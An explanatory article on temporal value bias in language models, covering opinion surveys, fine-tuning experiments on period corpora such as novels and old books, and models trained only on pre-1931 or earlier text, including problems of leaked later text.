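# Temporal value bias in AI systems trained on past and present text

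## How text from a period becomes a model's moral outlook

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing, and along with grammar and facts it picks up judgments about what people ought to do. Both the writing and the preferences of the developers who later adjust the model's answers come from particular years. As a result, the model's moral answers can fit the values of one period better than those of another, which is called temporal value bias. A model may judge a present-day question by the standards of older text, or it may describe or judge the past by present-day assumptions (presentism). To detect either bias, researchers need dated records of moral opinion, and the best source is surveys that repeat the same question over decades.

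### From a sentence to a judgment

One such question is whether people approve of a married woman earning money if her husband can support her. When Gallup asked Americans in 1936, 18% approved and 72% disapproved. Approval was 55% in 1969. Gallup reports that it was 81% when the National Opinion Research Center repeated the question in 1998, and YouGov's *Tracking Americans' opinion on women from the 1930s to today* reports 88% approval in an online poll from October 2025.

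Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, turned the 1936 question into an unfinished sentence about a wife who takes a job although her husband already earns enough, stopping at the word "is". A writer in 1930 might have finished it with "unfair to the men who need the place", and a writer in 2020 with "making her own choice" (both endings are invented here). A model trained only on text by writers like the first will give the first ending a high probability. The researchers gave twelve sentences of this kind to Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, and to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026. The two models took opposite sides on ten. Because the researchers deliberately chose contested subjects, this result does not show how far the models differ on moral topics in general.

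The mechanism is simple to state. Given the words so far, a model assigns a probability to every word that could follow. In training, the program looks up the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, takes the negative logarithm as a penalty, and shifts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the penalty shrinks. For a passage of T words, training reduces the average penalty:

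loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(word t | all words before t)

The loss is 0.69 for a word to which the model gave a probability of one half, and 4.6 for a word to which it gave one in a hundred. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. Suppose the sentence about the working wife occurs a hundred times, with a disapproving ending in eighty cases and an approving one in twenty. The best prediction is then 80% disapproving and 20% approving, and training doesn't check whether the writers who disapproved were right.

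Moral judgments learned in this way can be detected inside the model. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early model that learned by filling in blanked-out words. They converted questions such as "Should I lie?" into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, found the direction along which those lists vary most, and used a phrase's position along it as its moral score. The scores correlated well with people's ratings, although nobody had trained BERT to rate actions. That direction captured only about a quarter of the variation, so it is a rough summary of the lists. BERT had learned mostly from English books and the English Wikipedia, and the researchers caution that it may mainly reflect English-speaking cultures of the 21st century.

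Developers build a model in stages, and the stages have different dates. The *training corpus* is the text the model learns from. *Pretraining*, the first and longest stage, consists of the word prediction described above and produces a base model, which continues any text in the same manner. In *post-training*, the developers train the model further on example answers, ratings and written guidelines, which shape how it answers. The *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which, according to the developer, the corpus contains no text. A corpus with a cutoff of January 2026 can include text from many earlier decades, so it is not a sample of opinion in that month.

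Post-training can also hide the values a model learned in pretraining. According to *TimeCapsule* (2026), training on human ratings aligns a model's output with present-day ethical expectations, and a Victorian model without its racial and imperial assumptions would be useless to a historian studying them.

### Verdicts, accounts of a population, and associations

A model could call a wife's job perfectly acceptable, correctly estimate that 18% of Americans approved of it in 1936, and assign "office" to Ben and "wedding" to Julia when asked to match names with words. These results do not contradict one another, because the first measures the model's stated judgment, the second its knowledge of past opinion, and the third its associations between names and words.

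Calling the job acceptable is the model's own verdict. Most people mean such verdicts when they ask about a model's values, but verdicts are hard to obtain because post-trained models often don't take a side. Yakura and colleagues collected 300 trial answers from GPT-5.5, and 94 of them contained comments on the question but no position. The researchers then restricted the model to two possible answers, a format that partly shapes the verdict it produces.

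The 18% figure is an estimate of what some population thinks. A model can report the opinion of 1936 accurately without sharing it, just as a historian can, and a model that estimates present opinion poorly need not make old-fashioned moral judgments. Researchers can get such estimates by having the model answer as one imagined respondent after another and tallying the replies, or by asking outright for the percentages. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 59 questions about the economy from a Pew Research Center survey, using three base models and their post-trained versions. The base models always came closer to the real answers when playing respondents, while the post-trained versions generally did better when asked for percentages. For the largest pair, the average error was 0.443 for the base model and 0.643 for the post-trained version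 when they played respondents, and 0.460 and 0.347 when they estimated percentages directly. How accurately a model seems to report a public's opinion therefore depends a good deal on how researchers ask.

A model can reveal associations about women without being asked its opinion of them. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted a psychological test to measure such associations. The model receives a shuffled list of words and writes one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. The score is the share of Julia's words that concern weddings plus the share of Ben's words that concern the office, minus one. If each name gets seven words and five of them fit the stereotype, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43; an even split gives roughly zero and a perfect stereotype gives 1. On a standard bias test, GPT-4 had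 chosen "not enough info" for 98% of the questions that lacked the information for an answer, but on the new test it and seven other models all linked boys with science.

The gap between direct and indirect tests persists in newer models. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) replaced labels such as "Muslim" with cues such as praying five times a day. Models with downloadable weights showed more than six times as much bias in ambiguous situations with the cues as with the labels. Bias was highest for caste and lowest for gender.

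Associations of this kind can be typical of a particular period. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) traced how word associations in American text shifted along with stereotypes from decade to decade. But a link between women and the home may come from recent text as well as old text. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) treats implicit bias, in people and perhaps in models, as a product of statistical regularities in their surroundings, and text from last year contains such regularities too. To date an association, a researcher has to compare it with associations from known periods.

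### Lag, freeze, blend and flattening

A *survey wave* is one round of an opinion survey that repeats the same questions over the years. Much of the research on models relies on the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and has completed seven waves. The seventh surveyed 153,716 people in 80 countries, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). Constant wording matters when comparing answers over time. Our World in Data's *What percentage of the US public approves of working wives* (2017) shows a rise in approval, but the question varied slightly between polls before 1972 and stayed fixed from then on. A small part of the early rise could therefore come from the wording.

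A model's *implicit anchor* is the survey wave that its answers fit best when a question names no year. The term comes from *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026), which also uses "temporal flattening" for one of the four results below. The examples use an invented country where 60% of people approved of working wives in 2000, 70% in 2010, 80% in 2020 and 90% in 2030.

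| Finding | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | The model's values trail current opinion but move as opinion moves | A model of 2020 puts approval at 70%, and its successor of 2030 puts it at 80% |
| Freeze | The values stop moving | The models of 2020 and 2030 both put approval at 70% |
| Blend | The model carries the values of several periods, and the prompt decides which appears | The model objects to the job in the style of an old etiquette column and approves of it in the style of a staff handbook |
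| Temporal flattening | The model shows less difference between periods than really existed | Asked about 2000 and 2020, the model estimates 69% and 72% |

Freeze can also happen to a society under the influence of its models, which is the worry that models hold back moral change.

These results are easy to mistake for one another. Lag and freeze both produce an old answer, so telling them apart requires testing models of different ages. Blend can also look like lag. Suppose a quarter of the relevant sentences in a corpus come from writers who split as Americans did in 1936 (18% approval), and three quarters from writers who split as Americans did in 2025 (88%). A prompt with no hint of a date draws on both, so expected approval is 0.25 × 18% + 0.75 × 88% = 70.5%. The closest of the four polls on working wives quoted earlier is the 1998 poll, at 81%. A researcher would record an implicit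 anchor 27 years in the past, although no sentence in the corpus dates from the 1990s. Varying the prompt helps distinguish the two, because a blended model should move toward 18% when the prompt resembles a text from 1936, while a lagging model should not.

Grief-Albert and colleagues used survey answers from 2019, but their models were trained on text reaching into 2024 and 2025. They write that it is unclear whether models simulate the opinions of one era or a mixture.

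*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of flattening. The researchers assembled 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries, each pair covering one question in one country in an older and a newer year, and asked six models to estimate the percentages for both years. For each model, they excluded the quarter of cases in which its estimate matched no year well, so that ignorance would not be counted as flattening. In 80% to 87% of the pairs where real opinion had changed noticeably, both estimates were closer to the results from the same one of the two years. For example, Canadian views on abortion changed markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Meta's Llama-3.3-70B gave nearly the same figures for both years.

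The same study gives a weaker hint that models lag behind public opinion. When the question gave no year, the newest survey was the best match in only 46% to 48% of cases. That count includes opinions that hardly changed, for which the best-matching year is close to arbitrary, so it does not by itself show that models trail the public by any particular amount. All of these figures measure how models describe populations, so a model that understates past changes in Canadian opinion may still give an up-to-date verdict of its own on abortion.

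### Authors and populations

Surveys try to reach a cross-section of a public, but a corpus includes only some of the people who wrote. Yakura and colleagues note that the ability to write, publish and preserve texts was unevenly distributed, so surviving text over-represents literate and well-connected groups. They add that digitization, errors in machine reading and the choices of corpus builders narrow it further. They advise treating a model built on old text as an extension of what people wrote and kept, which is different from what "people in 1930" believed.

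Even a mild filter on whose opinions are published can greatly change what a model learns. In the 1936 figures, 18% favored working wives and 72% were against. If supporters had published twice as much per head as opponents, a third of the printed opinions would have been favorable, and a model trained on them would learn that proportion.

Supporters did publish. The Womans Press (1928), in New York, published a book on working wives with chapters on the home, the children and whether a second salary was a necessity, and an extract from the *Atlantic Monthly* piece "Meditations of a Wage-Earning Wife". The question was still open in print, although most of the public probably considered it settled, judging by the poll taken eight years later.

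Print can also amplify hostility. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a family of models trained only on Polish text published before 1918. When prompted with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", two of the models continued it as a newspaper column, and the smaller one produced the stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. When prompted with a neutral news opening, the larger model wrote a birth notice. The hostile column shows that the press of the time printed such talk, but not how many readers agreed with it.

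Yakura and colleagues roughly checked whether old text matches public opinion. For eight of their twelve items, they could compare the side the old-text model usually took with the majority in the earliest available Gallup poll. The two agreed on five, when chance alone would average four. The sample is tiny and the polls are later than the text, some by decades, so the mismatch could come from the filters, from real change in opinion over that time, or from chance. People also write for editors and readers, and *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, warns that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds behind them. Schramowski and colleagues attribute the norms in a model only to an "(unknown) group of people" who produced the data.

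### Dated and wrong

Calling an outlook "dated" describes when people held it. No survey can settle whether they were right. Schramowski and colleagues therefore treat morality descriptively. They score which norms a text carries, and they state that such models do not show what is actually right or wrong.

The distinction can seem pedantic in the case of working wives, since most readers will regard the move from 18% to 88% as an improvement. They may well be right, but the reasons for thinking so are moral ones, about fairness and freedom, and would hold just as well if opinion had moved the other way. Sometimes opinion moves in a direction that many of the same readers would regret. In survey results that Saha and colleagues reproduce, 7% of respondents in Bangladesh called army rule a good way of governing in 1996, and 39% did so in 2018. A model that reflected Bangladeshi opinion in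 1996 would be 22 years out of date on this question, and much more firmly opposed to military government. Opinion can also turn back, as it did between about 1999 and 2023 in six of the 40 countries that Daryani and colleagues followed. An old answer may then match public opinion again.

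## One network retrained on text from different periods

To test whether the date of a text changes a model's moral answers, researchers can copy one trained network several times, train each copy further on writing from a different period, and ask all the copies the same questions. This further training on a smaller, chosen body of text is usually called *fine-tuning*. Printed books let researchers include periods centuries before modern opinion polls began in the 1930s. Because the copies start out identical, any difference between their answers must come from the added text or from chance. But the original network was trained on modern text, and it is hard to tell how much that training still affects the copies.

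### How the Moral Choice Machine scores an action

*The Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment of this kind. The experiment used the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of 512 numbers and gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. The network had been trained on web forums, question-and-answer sites, news pages and Wikipedia.

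To score an action, the researchers checked whether a question about it lay closer to "yes" or to "no". They gave the network a question such as "Should I kill time?" and the answers "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not". As a measure of closeness they used the cosine, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

score = cos(yes, question) − cos(no, question)

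Suppose each list had only two numbers. "Should I marry?" is (0.8, 0.6), "Yes, you should" is (1, 0) and "No, you should not" is (0, 1). The cosines are 0.8 and 0.6, and the score is 0.2. Because the wording of a question affects the result, the researchers averaged the scores over ten forms, including "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?". If the other nine forms averaged 0.08, the final score for marrying would be (0.2 + 9 × 0.08) / 10 = 0.092. These numbers are invented, but real scores are about this size.

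Before any retraining, the method scored "kill time" at 0.009 and "kill people" at −0.047, correctly rating killing people as worse. Across 100 verbs, the scores also correlated well (0.73) with a separate measure of how closely each verb is associated with pleasant or unpleasant words. This correlation also reflects a weakness, which is that the method partly measures how pleasant the words are. "Harm people" scored −0.058, but adding pleasant adjectives, as in "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people", raised the score to 0.019. Comparisons between unrelated actions are also unreliable. For example, eating animal products scored worse than killing people.

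### Books from 1510, news from 1987

The researchers then retrained the encoder separately on each corpus. The main task was to predict the sentences before and after a given sentence. The news came from Reuters and the books from the British Library. A further corpus combined four religious works, including the Bible and the Quran, with the constitutions of 193 countries.

The paper labels its earliest books "1510–1600" where it describes the data and "1510–1699" where it reports results. The later end date is right, because the first file of the British Library's *Digitised Books* (2021), a collection of 49,455 scanned books, covers 1510 to 1699 and the next begins at 1700. The corpus therefore includes the 17th century.

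The table gives the size of each corpus and the rank of six actions among the 125 that the researchers scored, where 1 is the most approved.

| | News 1987 | News 1996–97 | News 2008–09 | Books 1510–1699 | Books 1700–1799 | Books 1800–1899 | Religious texts and constitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences (millions) | 0.1 | 11.7 | 12.1 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 230.6 | 0.2 |
| Become a good parent | 3 | 1 | 9 | 26 | 75 | 3 | 31 |
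| Go to church | 94 | 19 | 27 | 110 | 73 | 57 | 11 |
| Divorce my wife | 123 | 115 | 125 | 47 | 28 | 123 | 96 |
| Kill time | 51 | 76 | 1 | 63 | 79 | 24 | 16 |
| Be moral | 27 | 68 | 53 | 19 | 32 | 113 | 121 |
| Kill people | 107 | 123 | 84 | 75 | 98 | 122 | 67 |

According to *The Moral Choice Machine*, marrying and becoming a good parent scored very high in the news of 1987 and 1996–97 but lost importance by 2008–09, when going to work and going to school ranked second and third. Eating meat also became less acceptable over the three news corpora. The fairest comparison is between the two later corpora, which come from the same agency and are almost equal in size. Between them, becoming a good parent fell modestly, from first place to ninth. Killing time rose from 76th to first, which is hard to interpret as a change in moral values.

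The older books produced stranger results. In the 18th-century corpus the top action was "divorce a rich wife", and in the earliest corpus "torture my friend" came third. The paper states that killing people is extremely negative in all the sources, but killing people ranks near the middle in the earliest books and in the religious texts and constitutions, where "be moral" is fifth from the bottom. The network had first learned from web text, so old spelling and scanning errors may have distorted its rankings. Whatever the cause, a single rank from this experiment is weak evidence of what people of the time believed.

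Another problem is that the model ranks phrases its corpus doesn't contain. Four of the five top actions in the 1987 news, such as "smile to my friend", never occur there, even spread over two neighboring sentences. The verb "divorce" is missing altogether, yet "divorce my wife" ranked 123rd. That ranking must come from the encoder's earlier, modern training or from shifts in the meaning of related words. The researchers marked missing phrases in their tables but left explaining how they get their rankings to future work.

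### Bestsellers by decade

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) repeated the idea with much larger models and a more uniform kind of text. They collected 593 bestselling novels published between 1950 and 2019, with 64 to 97 books per decade. They fine-tuned three chat models (Meta's Llama 3 70B, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B) to continue passages from the novels, training a separate version of each for every decade, 21 in all.

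To check that the training had worked, the researchers measured what share of the names of people, places and organizations in a model's output also occurred in the novels of the 1950s. For Llama, this share rose from 0.4% before training to 23% after. The researchers then had each model complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" 50 times each, and used GPT-4 to sort the answers. In a check of 50 cases, GPT-4 sorted 92% correctly.

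The Llama model retrained on text from the 1950s made the chief executive a man in 60% of its answers and a woman in 8%. The 2010s model did so in 42% and 22%. Most of the remaining answers left the gender open. Each model gave 50 answers, so the number of women rose from 4 to 11. If both models had the same tendencies, a gap at least that wide would turn up about one time in eleven. The results across all seven decades are more convincing. The models of the first four decades produced 12 women in 200 answers, and those of the last three produced 23 in 150.

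Madhusudan and colleagues write that their main trends are consistent across all three models, but their full results only partly support this. The table compares the 1950s model with the 2010s model in each family.

| Share of answers, 1950s → 2010s | Llama 3 70B | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive is a woman | 8% → 22% | 20% → 22% | 14% → 30% |
| A woman does the housework | 50% → 18% | 34% → 16% | 32% → 28% |
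| A woman is engaged to a woman | 2% → 12% | 2% → 10% | 16% → 22% |
| The brilliant mathematician is Black | 28% → 6% | 20% → 34% | 14% → 10% |
| The person who defaced a monument is Muslim | 22% → 48% | 22% → 32% | 38% → 42% |

Engagements between women became more common in every model family, and housework by women became less common. Gemini's portrayal of chief executives hardly changed, and Black mathematicians became more common in its output but nearly disappeared from Llama's. Llama's association of Islam with vandalism rose from 26% in the 1990s to 38% in the 2000s, which the researchers connect with attitudes after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Those attitudes may be part of the explanation, but the figure was already 36% in Llama's model of the 1980s.

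An older method, which counts which words occur near each other, gave the researchers no result for "CEO" in the 1950s because the term does not occur in that decade's novels. They consider it an advantage that fine-tuned models can still answer. But such a model has to combine the word's meaning from its modern training with what it learned from the novels about bosses, offices and men. Its answer is therefore an extrapolation, much like the verdict on divorce from a model trained on news that never mentions divorce.

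The sentence completions measure a model's associations, not its judgments, and none of these percentages measure opinion. A novelist whose executives are all men may be describing the companies of the day, satirizing them, or not thinking about gender at all. A novel can also be set earlier than it was written. *Valley of the Dolls*, one of the novels in the 1960s set, opens in September 1945. Most of the novelists were white, and men outnumbered women, though by less in recent decades. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the novelists' views from those of society, and that bestsellers may over-represent the mainstream.

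### A model for every century

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, came closer to measuring values. They wanted models that could stand in for people of the past, to study how AI systems might follow moral change. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they continued pretraining two sizes of Llama 3 on text from that century, drawn from a collection that runs from 1221 to 2022. Because a model trained only on old books answers questions poorly, they added a short round of training on about 3,000 questions and answers. They had GPT-4 select ones without value judgments or references to any period, so that this stage would not introduce modern opinions.

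The researchers then gave the models a large moral questionnaire and summarized each model's answers as 19 numbers, which cover topics such as rules against deceiving people, loyalty to a group, and views on the origin of the universe. On questions of worldview, models of distant centuries tended to differ more than models of neighboring ones. On five basic moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), the models of all nine centuries were much the same.

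Qiu and colleagues suggest that some basic parts of morality have been fairly stable throughout history. That may be true, but the experiment can't establish it, because the nine models share a modern ancestor and would resemble each other even if values had changed over the centuries. The researchers concede that the models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values, and they trained a second set in the hope of doing better.

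The wording of the old text was also more recent than its dates suggest, because the researchers ran it through Mistral-7B, a small modern language model, to repair scanning errors. They told it to clean up badly damaged passages and to translate old English and foreign languages into modern English. A passage dated 1491, on praying for a dying friend, reads smoothly today. This is *leakage*, which means that later text or judgments enter a model meant to know only an earlier period. A faithful translation may preserve a 15th-century opinion, but the translator still chooses every moral term used to express it.

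A sample answer shows the mixture. When asked how God and the King are related, the larger 13th-century model answered that God rules all creation, including the King, and that the King is accountable to God. Its answer also included the modern, textbook-like remark that "in many monarchies" people often consider the King to be appointed by God. The 21st-century model answered that the relationship depends on culture and religion. The answers differ in the expected direction, although both sound like an encyclopedia.

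A century is also a long period for one model to cover. *Chronologic* points out that people in 1876 differed among themselves as much as people do in 2026, so a single model of the 19th century has to merge many opposing views.

### How much of the modern network remains

Modern text can still influence the bestseller models' answers. One prompt concerned a female coworker who introduces "her partner" at an office party. The Llama model trained on novels of the 1950s made the partner a woman in 74% of its answers, the same share as the 2010s model. It can hardly have learned this from 1950s bestsellers. When the prompt said instead that a woman had just "got engaged", the 1950s model named a woman in only 2% of answers. Some of the partners may have been business partners, but the most likely explanation is that the model follows present-day usage for "partner" and the novels for "engaged".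 If so, the model mixes the two periods, and a single word in the prompt can determine which one its answer reflects.

*Chronologic* gives a rough estimate of what fine-tuning recovers. It uses English texts from 1831 to 1930 to test whether a model gives the real passage a higher probability than false or anachronistic alternatives. On questions about missing sentences and phrases, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B, a modern Chinese model, from 8.6% to 36.2%. Talkie, trained only on old text, reached 39.5%. Other questions asked for a passage from a particular point of view, such as that of an Indian nationalist historian in 1922. On these, fine-tuning raised Qwen's accuracy only from 9.5% to 14.9%, while Talkie reached 24.9%.

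Talkie is nearly twice Qwen's size, which may explain some of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because a model of Talkie's size trained on web text scored just 13.6% on the same questions. Fine-tuning thus seems to teach a period's wording more readily than its points of view. This is a problem for anyone trying to recover an era's values, since a model can sound convincingly old while its answers still reflect modern assumptions.

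### The corpus as a cause

A simplified formula shows what such experiments can still establish. Let b be the answer of the modern model before fine-tuning, v the answer that the old text alone would support, and w the fraction of the distance from b to v that fine-tuning covers:

answer after fine-tuning = (1 − w) × b + w × v

Suppose, using invented figures, that the modern model makes 40% of chief executives women, while novels from the 1950s would support 2% and those from the 2010s 30%. If fine-tuning moves the model halfway from 40% to the figure each set of novels supports, the two fine-tuned models give 21% and 35%. The difference between them is 14 points, half the difference between the two sets of novels. Both models started at 40%, so the starting point cannot have produced the difference, provided that training moved both the same fraction of the way.

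Retraining can show that a corpus causes a change in a model's answers because the researchers changed the text and kept everything else constant. A survey of finished models cannot show this, since those models also differ in size, design, post-training and much else. The retrained models do not preserve the level, so nobody who saw only the 21% could work back to the 2% without knowing b and w. The formula also predicts temporal flattening, since any w below 1 shrinks the distance between periods.

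Evidence from real networks only partly fits this account. Madhusudan and colleagues fine-tuned three families of models on the same novels. Llama then mentioned Christianity and Islam less often than before, while Gemini mentioned both more often. But after fine-tuning, all three families made the nurse a woman in 69% to 73% of answers. The researchers conclude that the books shape the biases, rather than the network's design or earlier training.

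The answers about chief executives also depended on which modern network was the starting point. Averaged over all seven decades, women held the post in 26% of Gemini's answers and 10% of Llama's, although both were retrained on the same novels. This 16-point gap is slightly larger than the change that sixty years of fiction produced in Llama.

It is unclear whether the date of the text or something else about it causes these differences. The corpora of the Moral Choice Machine differ greatly in size and kind, and newswire and scripture would be expected to differ even if they were written in the same year. The novels are better matched, but a decade's set contains fewer than a hundred books, and a few unusual thrillers could shift a result that rests on 50 answers. A researcher could check this by randomly splitting each decade's novels in half and training a separate model on each half.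 If the two 1950s models differed from each other as much as they differed from the 2010s models, the decade would explain little. The researchers did train Gemini on two separate sets of novels, but each set mixed all the decades. They were testing whether it mattered that a model might have seen the books before, and it did not, as measured by shared names.

Better controls would make the comparison between periods more reliable, but the retrained models would still start from a network trained on modern text. To avoid this, researchers have to train a new model from scratch on old text alone, as Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) did in *A Language Model from 1913*, using a corpus of 54 billion words and word fragments.

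## Talkie and other models trained only on old text

Developers train a *historical language model* from scratch, using only text written before a chosen date. Unlike a fine-tuned copy of a modern model, it doesn't build on earlier training on modern text, but later judgments can still get in if the corpus accidentally includes later text or if the developers use modern models to teach it how to answer questions. Both happened with Talkie, the largest such model its developers knew of when they released it in April 2026.

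### Building Talkie

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The text ends on December 31, 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to that date, and the cutoff doesn't mark a turning point in moral opinion.

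Nearly all of this text existed only on paper, so software had to read it from scans. Conventional text-recognition programs make many mistakes. On one page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "Dorothy" came out as "Dor(|tliy". In controlled experiments, a model trained on the output of these programs learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to about 70%. Newer AI programs read scans more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that they tend to insert modern facts into old pages, which would defeat the purpose of training only on old text.

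Recognition errors may also affect which opinions reach a model. Conventional programs perform worst on complicated layouts, and a newspaper page is harder to read than a page of a novel. The corpus of *Wieszcz-XIX*, the family of Polish models, consists mostly of periodicals. Its developer, Szymon Kocur, tried to correct twenty short passages by hand but had to give up on nine because lines from neighboring columns had run together or sentences broke off. An argument in a newspaper is therefore probably more likely to reach a model in fragments than one in a book.

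Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The two models perform similarly on basic language and number tasks. Talkie does worse on tests of knowledge, although leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap. The twin is useful for studying values because a difference between the two models' moral answers can't come from size or design. It could still come from the kind of text each was trained on, such as patents for Talkie and web forums for the twin, rather than the text's age.

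### Four models for comparison

Economic historians in Zurich built Ranke-4B. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) calls it "time-locked" because nobody has to instruct it to ignore later events. Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model of classical Chinese whose intended cutoff is the First Opium War.

| Model | Training text | Cutoff | Parameters | Amount of text |
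|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | English books, press, patents and court decisions | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | Dated historical text | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | English, 98% of it books from Harvard's library | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish, mostly periodicals | 1918 | 47, 107 or 349 million | 3.1 billion words |
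| Lüshi-1840 | Classical Chinese books | 1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters |

Ranke-4B is the only one of the five models with several cutoffs, which the developer news site daily.dev lists in its summary of the project. A researcher could ask the 1929 and 1939 versions the same moral question and attribute a difference in their answers to what people wrote in between. But each version learns from everything before its cutoff, so the two share most of their text. Suppose, using invented figures, that nine tenths of the 1939 version's text is older than 1930, and that approval of some practice in print rose from 20% before 1930 to 60% in the following decade. The 1939 corpus would then contain 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 24% approval. A 40-point change in print would appear as a 4-point change between the models, a severe case of temporal flattening. Any corpus that accumulates text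 over a long period has the same problem.

### Later text in an old corpus

Later text can get into the training data when a book from 1890 carries an introduction from 1950, or when a library catalog has the wrong year. Levine and colleagues wrote a program that looks for telltale sequences of words, and removed the documents it flagged. The program missed some, so Talkie can give a few details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name his New Deal laws.

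Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their own models to library catalogs, which may list every volume of a journal under the year the series began. TypewriterLM had information about the republic of Czecho-Slovakia, founded in 1918, probably from a yearbook on American mineral resources that first appeared in 1882. An earlier version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. The Ranke-4B project tries to avoid such errors. DGoettlich explained on the forum Hacker News that the team drops documents with doubtful dates and uses the latest date when there are several candidates (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025).

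Open collections of classical Chinese give at best a dynasty for each text, so there were almost no dates to check. Liu first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This method put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of 502–557. The resulting corpus effectively ended in 1644 but contained material from the 20th century. When Liu prompted the model with the list of emperors' reign names up to the one in use in 1840, it continued with the next one.

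For a second attempt, Liu had Claude Sonnet 5.5, a modern model, sort about 9,600 books by date, based on their titles, categories and first 160 characters. Liu then deleted passages that showed signs of later origin. The remaining books formed the corpus of Lüshi-1840. A search for other signs of later origin, which the cleaning had not used, still found later text, including 2,741 notes in a medical classic by its 1924 editor.

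To test such models for information from after their cutoffs, Luo and colleagues asked several of them about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. By the looser of two standards, Talkie's chat version gave correct details about 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. The figures for one chat version of TypewriterLM were 20.3% and 0.6%. Leaked facts therefore seem rare, though a model that recalls only a fifth of the events before its cutoff will also fail to recall many that leaked.

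Leaked values are harder to find than leaked knowledge of events. Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 may have entered TypewriterLM without showing up in their test, because detecting them would require someone to elicit particular answers and judge them. A marriage manual from 1955 that was mistakenly given an earlier date might not mention Hitler or the United Nations, so it could go undetected by every filter and every quiz about events.

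A small amount of later text could matter on subjects that older print seldom discussed. Kocur found that later texts made up at least 0.04% of the Polish corpus, and that those from the same source made up at most 0.38%. They include eleven volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s, which were included because the library classifies works by literary epoch. Proust wrote at length about homosexuality, which most publications of the time avoided. If a corpus held 1,000 passages on such a subject and leaked books added 200, a sixth of the passages on it would be later text, even if the leaked books were a tiny share of the whole corpus.

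### Teaching an old model to answer

In *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) notes that Talkie comes in two versions, a base model and a chat model. To make the chat model, the developers needed examples of questions and good answers. Ready-made collections would have brought in modern knowledge and modern expectations of a chatbot, so Levine and colleagues extracted question-and-answer pairs from old reference works with a regular structure, including cookbooks, encyclopedias, letter-writing manuals and etiquette guides such as *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859).

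This material may pull the chat model toward an earlier period than its cutoff suggests. A historian who tested Talkie before its release argues in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that the base model has good knowledge of the 1920s, while the chat model's answers are closer to late Victorian polite conversation. Etiquette guides are also largely rules about proper conduct. A model that learns to answer from them may learn to give firm judgments, and a reader could mistake that firmness for an attitude of the period.

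The next stage, by contrast, used a modern model. The developers had Talkie answer new prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged how well each answer followed the instructions. Training then made the preferred answers more likely. The average rating Claude gave Talkie's answers rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. In a last round, the developers trained Talkie on selected conversations it had with another modern model, Claude Opus 4.6.

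Claude's feedback could have changed Talkie's moral verdicts even though nobody asked Claude to rate them, because a judge's preferences can affect more than the behavior it is asked to judge. After this stage, the earlier version of Talkie wrote in numbered lists like those on a modern website. Levine and colleagues accept that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes Talkie's behavior less true to its period, and they hope to use historical models as judges in the future. It is still an open question whether Talkie's moral verdicts changed too, which researchers could test by comparing how both public versions complete the same unfinished sentences.

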